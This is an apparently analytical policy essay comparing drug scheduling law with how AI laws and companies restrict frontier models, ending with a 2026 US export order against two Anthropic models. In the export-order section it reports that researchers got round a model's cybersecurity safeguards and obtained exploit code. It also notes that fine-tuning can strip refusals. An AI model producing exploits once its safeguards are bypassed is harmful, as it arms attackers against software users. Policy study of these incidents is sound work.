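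Some buyers found other sellers. In Manchester, dealers appeared on the streets almost at once, often near the shops that had closed. The survey figures on buying from shops and from strangers also suggest this shift, but they are less precise than they look because the later surveys also asked about nitrous oxide.

Fewer adults used the drugs, probably in large part because of the Act. Greater reluctance to admit illegal drug use probably doesn't explain the fall, because it came almost entirely among people who admitted using other illegal drugs and had little reason to hide this one. But nitrous oxide use stayed at about 2.3%, and overall drug use did not fall. The survey also covers only households, so it misses prisoners and most homeless people.

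The figures on deaths are harder to interpret. The two counts combined doubled from 167 to 334, although Scottish officials define a related death more broadly. Most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative that users often took with heroin or methadone. The review could not determine what the Act contributed to either trend.

One of the Act's stated aims was to end the game of "cat and mouse" with chemists, and the Home Office concluded that the Act had not done so. The count of new substances is small and depends on which samples laboratories receive. A Welsh testing service found fewer different drugs of this kind after the ban, 73 in a year compared with 128 before. New ones still kept arriving, and the Home Office suggested that chemists were designing them for other countries, or to escape the 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties. If the second explanation is right, a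 broad ban does not remove the incentive to invent variants while a list with heavier penalties remains in force.

The campaign group Transform was harsher, saying in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the review "admits" failure on many of the Act's goals, including reducing use by children and homeless people. Transform was right about children. The evidence on homeless users was mixed. In a small survey in Exeter, the share who took these drugs regularly fell from 61% to 25% in seven months, but drug workers in other cities saw no change.

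There has been little public evaluation since. The ACMD wrote a report on how the 2016 and 1971 Acts work together, but gave it to the Home Office in confidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, a minister said the government had no plans to change either law substantially.

### Why Britain still listed nitazenes

The ACMD noted in its advice on nitazenes, a family of opioids, that supplying them was already a crime under the 2016 Act. Only two, etonitazene and clonitazene, were on the list under the 1971 Act. Britain later added more by name, and in January 2025 it added a structural description covering the family.

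Unlike the 2016 Act, the 1971 Act makes simple possession a crime everywhere. It also punishes supply more severely, with a maximum of life imprisonment for Class A drugs such as nitazenes. In 2017, people jailed for supply offences involving Class A drugs got 45 months on average, while those jailed under the 2016 Act for possession with intent to supply got 10. Prosecutors also have an easier job under the 1971 Act, since they need to show only what the compound is.

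The 2016 Act treats a mild stimulant and a lethal opioid alike, so raising its penalties to suit nitazenes would also have raised them for someone selling laughing gas. Defining nitazenes by their chemical structure instead let the government single out one dangerous family. The drafters still had to avoid covering useful medicines, because nitazenes share a ring system with omeprazole, a common treatment for stomach acid, and several other non-opioid drugs.

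In November 2023, before it added these nitazene controls, the government moved nitrous oxide to Class C of the 1971 Act and made recreational possession an offence. The ACMD had advised in 2015 that the drug's harms did not justify this.

The two laws can also conflict. A temporary order under the 1971 Act does not make possession an offence, and it removes the drug from the 2016 Act, which bans possession in prison. When the ACMD asked for temporary orders on etizolam and the opioid U-47,700 in December 2016, the minister refused because the orders would have made possession legal in prison. Neither drug came under permanent control until June 2017.

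### A test for opioids

A narrower effect is easier to measure than "psychoactive". The Congressional Research Service describes a US bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, that would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists" in Schedule I. These are drugs that activate the receptor through which heroin, fentanyl, nitazenes and orphines all work. The bill would have covered nitazenes and orphines before anyone sold them in the United States, and left out inactive relatives of fentanyl.

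To test a drug, a laboratory would grow cells that carry the receptor, add the drug in increasing concentrations and measure the response inside the cells. The results give the drug's efficacy and potency. Efficacy is the largest response the drug can produce, usually expressed as a percentage of the response to a reference drug. Potency is measured as the concentration that produces half of the drug's largest response, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

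A law that defined opioids as agonists of the opioid receptor would need a minimum efficacy (how strongly a compound activates the receptor) and a minimum potency (how low a concentration is enough). Naloxone, the overdose antidote, attaches to the receptor without activating it, so it is not an agonist. Buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, activates the receptor only partly, so the minimum efficacy would determine whether the law covered it. Without a minimum potency, the law would also cover compounds that work only at concentrations no user could reach.

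A law that set its cut-off at morphine's potency would be hard to apply to clonitazene. The ACMD reports that the drug was about as potent as morphine in laboratory tests but only a third to a fifth as potent when people swallowed it. Results also vary between laboratories, whose estimates for brorphine, the first orphine, range from a third of fentanyl's potency to ten times its potency. A workable statute would have to specify the test method and the reference drug as well as the potency threshold.

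A test on cells in a dish also can't show how the body changes a drug or whether the drug reaches the brain. Codeine has little effect on the receptor until the body turns some of it into morphine, so a simple cell test could miss it. The test would catch loperamide, an over-the-counter diarrhoea remedy, because it activates the receptor strongly, even though it barely enters the brain at normal doses. The class would also include morphine, fentanyl, oxycodone and methadone, all of which doctors prescribe. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, so Congress would have needed exemptions here too, and a way to exempt new painkillers as companies developed them.

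### New Zealand's approval scheme

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 also defined drugs by their effect, but it let a company sell a recreational drug if the company first convinced a regulator that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. The government no longer had to prove that each new drug was dangerous, and untested drugs were illegal by default. The Act excluded medicines, alcohol, tobacco and food, as Britain's law did.

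Testing would take years, so the Act gave some existing products interim approval, which let licensed shops keep selling them, but only to adults. These were mostly synthetic cannabinoids, and reports of addiction and disorder around the shops soon turned the public against the products. In May 2014, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, though the regulator could still use them as evidence of danger.

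Companies had almost no practical way to meet the standard, because toxicologists normally test a new drug on animals before giving it to people. Ten years later, the regulator had not approved a single product. A scheme designed to create a legal market had become a ban, and an illegal trade in synthetic cannabinoids continued. The failure reflects the lack of a usable test more than a flaw in requiring sellers to prove safety, which medicines regulators have done for decades.

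A law that defines drugs by their effect can cover drugs its drafters never imagined, but it needs a test, a threshold and a set of exemptions. Who must run the test matters most before there is a result. In Britain, the new drug is already illegal at that point, but the prosecutor has to wait for the result. In New Zealand, the seller has to wait for it before selling the drug.

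## How do present AI laws and companies decide which models are restricted?

Most AI laws existing in late 2026 single out powerful models, usually by the amount of computation used in training, and give the developer duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. They do not specify who may use a model, and companies make most of those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the public a model with strong safeguards and give vetted security workers a less restricted version.

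| What the rule depends on | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The model's name | The US export order of June 2026, which restricted two models |
| Training compute | EU AI Act (above 10²⁵ operations); California and New York (above 10²⁶) |
| The developer's size | California and New York (yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties) |
| Capability or impact | The EU's power to designate models; US Executive Order 14409, for cyber capabilities |
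| The user's identity and the model's safeguards | Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers |

### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. A model also enters the category if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

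A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks start earlier if the company already knows that the model will cross it. In the same notification, the company can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The US ban on fentanyl relatives gives the maker of a harmless relative no similar way to argue for an exception.

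For the second route, Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
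- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The official criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include no weights or minimum score, so a company can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that break into computer systems by running long chains of commands.

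*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, because the annex mentions biological sequences. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The argument seems a fair reading of the Act, though the Commission would still have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed the same problem by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

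A designation has no expiry date. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new, detailed reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A temporary drug order lapses unless the DEA finishes the permanent listing.

### The EU's missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

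The Act's rules apply to any model that meets its conditions for the category, whether or not the Commission has named it. U.S. law treats fentanyl relatives the same way. But without a list, outsiders can't easily tell which models the Commission puts in the category, and a business that builds on someone else's model may want to know.

The Commission evidently has a working idea of which providers have systemic-risk models. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*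 (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Placing a model in the systemic-risk category can therefore lead to a restriction on access, but doesn't automatically impose one.

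Most of these duties depend on the company placing the model on the EU market. Huxiu calls this a loophole, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were at that stage. The gap may be narrower than the commentary suggests, because the notification duty can begin before release and the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

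### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

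The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs for a model to be covered. When the governor signed the act that December, she and the legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has passed a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Huxiu points out that developing a model is one of the triggers for regulation under the act, so it can apply to a company before release. The main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. Before that, the laws work less directly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and yearly outside audits.

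AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These rules don't restrict access to models, so a Californian company that publishes its framework and follows it can still offer its frontier model to anyone.

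The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a firm's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A start-up with a very capable model avoids the heaviest duties, which a rich company with a weaker model may face. Drug law has no such test, and the same schedule applies to a kitchen chemist and a pharmaceutical firm.

In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would reach AI developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could then inspect the developer and order it to test its models, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This would not depend on the model's name or compute.

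### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute has an advantage that almost no measure of a drug has, which is that a developer can calculate it before the product exists. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵, operations. The company must choose both numbers before it books the computers, so it knows well in advance whether it will cross the EU threshold.

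An outsider can get a similar figure from the hardware. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they will also perform about 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company could make that estimate from its own records without seeing the model.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the research group GovAI, adds that compute correlates with capability and risk. It concludes that compute is the most suitable metric now available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. This modest claim fits the EU's use of compute as the basis for a presumption that a company can try to rebut. To take more advantage of the early warning compute provides, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. Their proposal appears in *Collection of External Scientific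 Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre.

Outsiders could check this number, but they may not do so. In November 2026 three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

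### How a capable model can stay under the threshold

**Better methods.** Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range so wide that it's hard to plan around. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement would fall below 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate and in about seven months at the fast one. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it used to catch. If companies keep spending more on training, it would also catch models that are no longer near the frontier.

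**More computation at the time of use** lets a model try a problem many times, or reason for longer before it answers, without adding to its training compute. This works well for finding software flaws, because an attacker can run each attempted exploit and see whether it works. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 92%.

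Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's non-binding code, and found that none imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs. He suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a gap of roughly that size would put the second model below every threshold in the table.

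A small model distilled from a larger one can gain some of its capability, yet may have used far less training compute than the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so California's rule that later training counts towards the total makes little difference to most fine-tuned models. If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, another 1% leaves the model at about half the threshold, even if all the extra training was in breaking into computers. The New York legislators' June 2025 version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

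Ansari keeps compute as a first filter and argues that regulators need other controls for what happens after training. That looks right for models that find software flaws, because compute measures the effort that went into a model, and a small model trained mostly on security work could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained mostly on other things.

### Who can change the numbers

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers in the Act. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and Article 52 lets it update the Annex XIII criteria.

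The Commission had not changed the compute threshold by 27 July 2026, when the figure in the consolidated text was still 10²⁵. An internal Commission document from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for follow-up rules, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the criteria for designating models were among the items the Commission "de-prioritized". This order is strange if the concern is models below the threshold, since the Commission uses designation to cover them. The existing criteria still apply, so the Commission can designate a model without new rules.

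In California, changing the threshold takes a new statute. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and can recommend changes to the legislature. No state official or agency can bring a single model below the threshold under the law, as the Commission can. California is roughly like a country whose parliament has to amend the drug laws for each new compound.

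### How Anthropic and OpenAI sort their users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company said a wide release would be too dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

By November Anthropic had a different arrangement. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day and described them as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos, and they must apply. The two names mark different safeguards and admission rules for the same model.

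OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several levels. Users who pass stricter identity checks can get help with more sensitive work. In April 2026 the highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI was then expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It was therefore admitting far more people than Anthropic.

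OpenAI later added GPT-5.5 and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber to the programme. Verified defenders who use GPT-5.5 through the programme get more help with defensive tasks than ordinary GPT-5.5 users do, though OpenAI still restricts some requests. A verified defender and an ordinary user can therefore get different answers to the same question about a software flaw.

A government list that named only Mythos 5.2 would not cover Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying abilities. Listing the underlying model would cover both, but it would also take a public product away from everyone who uses Fable for ordinary work. The companies avoid this choice because they control the safeguards and the accounts as well as the weights.

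The companies' tiers have two weaknesses. Each company sets its own admission rules and can loosen them when a competitor does, and the controls work only while the company runs the model. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit the use of models, and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. But he judged them ready only where the provider cooperates and users have low to medium skill. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may remove its trained refusals, which leaves only outside controls such as account bans. Those controls don't work when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

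### Codeine in cough medicine

US drug law has long placed the same substance in different schedules depending on how it is prepared. Codeine alone is in Schedule II. Tablets that combine up to 90 milligrams of it with another active medicine, such as paracetamol, are in Schedule III. Cough medicines with no more than 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres, mixed with other active ingredients, are in Schedule V. The practical differences are large. For example, a pharmacist cannot refill a Schedule II prescription but can refill one for the cough medicine if the doctor allows it.

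The same logic applies to Fable and Mythos. The underlying model corresponds to codeine, and Fable corresponds to a preparation that Anthropic considers safe enough for general sale. This suggests that a legal tier could also cover a model together with its safeguards, so that a law could restrict the raw model without restricting every product built on it.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. A laboratory can check whether a bottle contains 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 millilitres and get the same answer next year. Safeguards have no agreed unit of strength, and one that works today may fail when somebody finds a new way to phrase a request. But Anthropic can repair Fable's safeguards after release, while a drug manufacturer can't change a bottle it has already sold.

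An open-weight model would be a poor candidate for the milder tier. Its developer could release it with the same safeguards as a hosted product, but users could remove them with further training. Releasing it would be like selling cough medicine from which anyone could cheaply extract unlimited amounts of pure codeine.

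## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models by name?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Unlike a temporary drug order, this order had no notice period or expiry date. No court ruled on whether it was legal.

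### Eighteen days

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which had filters meant to block risky cybersecurity requests. Only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use the less restricted Mythos 5. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

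Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

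A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national to access the two models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. It was written by lawyers for a company that later sued over the order. Anthropic turned off both models that night and left its older ones running.

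Company staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restriction. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the annex "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back while Fable 5 remained unavailable, probably because officials could approve Mythos 5's users one by one.

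Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in his third letter, on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department can bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

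### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind. Semafor also reported that officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Sacks cited the bypass itself, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

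Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the technique was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. In later tests, every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards that resist every attack, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

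These tests came from the company with the most to lose, but the government published no evidence of its own. The tests suggest that the Amazon researchers had not reached any ability unique to Mythos. A better technique might still have reached one, and officials had to judge that risk as well.

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and had not needed a review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments take place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. By Anthropic's account, the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards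 that had prompted the order, although they may have reached that view only after it was issued.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but the government had published no criteria that outsiders could check it against. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what his criteria were and whether other public models had the same capability.

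### The powers behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private letter in which BIS tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS can send one without first making a rule or inviting comments, and it had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a report by Cyber Security News, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited.

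One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The House members pointed out that the same section requires departments to consult each other and the public to be notified when the government identifies such a technology, and asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do.

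The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the military-intelligence rule. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give such a finding some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person in the world. This order applied the same licence requirement to all of them, including, for example, a Canadian dentist who used Fable 5 to write invoices.

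### Is remote use an export?

Both powers concern exports, and Anthropic was probably not exporting anything. A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, and the model's weights stay on the server.

Rozenshtein considers what else the government might have meant to control. The model's weights are plainly technology, but a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some of the model's answers might also be technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer could help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify controlling those answers, but the letter covered the whole model.

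The remaining possibility is that access itself is the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this idea with the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions to the same effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on. The House evidently doubted that existing law covered remote use, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it.

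In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern. The government's more specific argument is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities through remote access alone. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. This is a strong reply as a reading of the current rules, but distillation remains a risk.

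Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so no judge ruled on the argument. The Toubys got a Supreme Court ruling on temporary scheduling because the government prosecuted them. Anthropic obeyed the order at once and had its models back within three weeks, so Legion no longer had a harm for a court to remedy.

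### The letter and a temporary drug order

| | Temporary scheduling of a drug | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Finding required | Imminent hazard to public safety, after considering three factors | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use or diversion |
| Notice | At least 30 days | None |
| Publication | Federal Register | Private letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June |
| Duration | Two years, plus up to one more | Until a later letter changes or withdraws it |
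| Review | Defendants can challenge the order at their trial | Export law excludes the usual court review of agency decisions |
| Scope | A named molecule with its salts and isomers, whoever sells it | Two named models from one company |

The whole episode was shorter than the notice period the DEA must observe before it can list a drug. A government that fears an attack within days has a good reason to want that speed. But the requirement had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate to have it lifted. The DEA's mistaken ban on benzylfentanyl, by contrast, lapsed on its own. Spencer Fane adds that the 30 June letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department restores the requirement.

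### Which models the letter covered

The operative sentence in Lutnick's letter covers "the Mythos or Fable models", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That sentence does not mention fine-tuned variants or later versions. The Harvard essay quotes fuller names from the letter, "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model".

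Renaming either model would probably not have exempted it from the licence requirement, which applied to the model itself. Similarly, a listed drug remains illegal when a dealer gives it a new street name. A fine-tuned variant is a harder case, because its weights differ from those of Fable 5 and the sentence does not specify how much a model can change before it becomes a different one.

Fable 5.2 would have needed a licence if "the Fable models" meant the whole family, but not if the phrase was short for the two models' full names. The narrower reading seems stronger, because the letter gives those names and courts tend to read unclear criminal provisions in the defendant's favour. Anthropic might still have kept a successor offline, because it treated the original order so cautiously.

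This gap would have mattered little for Anthropic's own models, because Lutnick could have sent another letter the same day. A bigger gap was that a letter to Anthropic does not bind other developers, such as OpenAI, and would not have covered a model that another company had distilled from Fable 5. The 30 June settlement was broader than the order in one respect, because Anthropic's promises also covered its future models.

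### An emergency list in export law

Export law already has a temporary list that is closer to a drug schedule. In 2012, BIS created the 0Y521 category for items that no existing entry covers but that it wants to control quickly, for example because they give a significant military or intelligence advantage. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521.

A listing lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international export control group. Any further renewal requires the head of BIS to decide that it serves national security or foreign policy.

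In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite and other geospatial images. It published the entry, put it into force the same day and took comments afterwards. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry covered any program specially designed for the task that had all of four functions, including letting a user mark examples of an object and training a network on them. It did not name any products. BIS renewed the listing in 2021 and 2022.

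Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the same category for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Unlike the June letter, such an entry would be public, apply to every developer and expire unless BIS renewed it. It would not settle the dispute over whether remote use counts as an export. Sending image-analysis software to a foreign buyer is plainly an export, but letting a foreigner query a model remotely may not be.

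### Turning off a hosted model

Anthropic's two models went offline worldwide within hours. An order scheduling a drug cannot remove it from circulation that quickly, because the DEA often does not know who makes a new drug and cannot take back the doses that dealers have sold. A hosted model has a known supplier that can shut off access.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as storage sites that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has little more than account registrations. This is a fair objection to a rule that requires separating foreign users from Americans, which Anthropic could not do, but it is much weaker against a complete shutdown, because the supplier controls the servers.

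A complete shutdown also takes the model away from every lawful user, whereas the DEA's temporary orders mostly cover drugs that no doctor prescribes. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and security teams using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost it too.

A shutdown order would not work on an open-weight model, because there is no practical way to contain one after publication, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A letter to an American company also cannot restrict foreign hosted models. In Anthropic's comparison tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws that Fable 5 did.

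### Proposals for a temporary power

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and stated that it created no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export order made this testing voluntary "in name only". OpenAI, for instance, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

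The Center, a liberal think tank, still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override an order. It mainly fears favouritism, because under secret rules an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, sets out such a power in detail. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and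 the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The bill would also stop federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model on these grounds. A future Secretary might still send an export letter and cite the risk of diversion instead.

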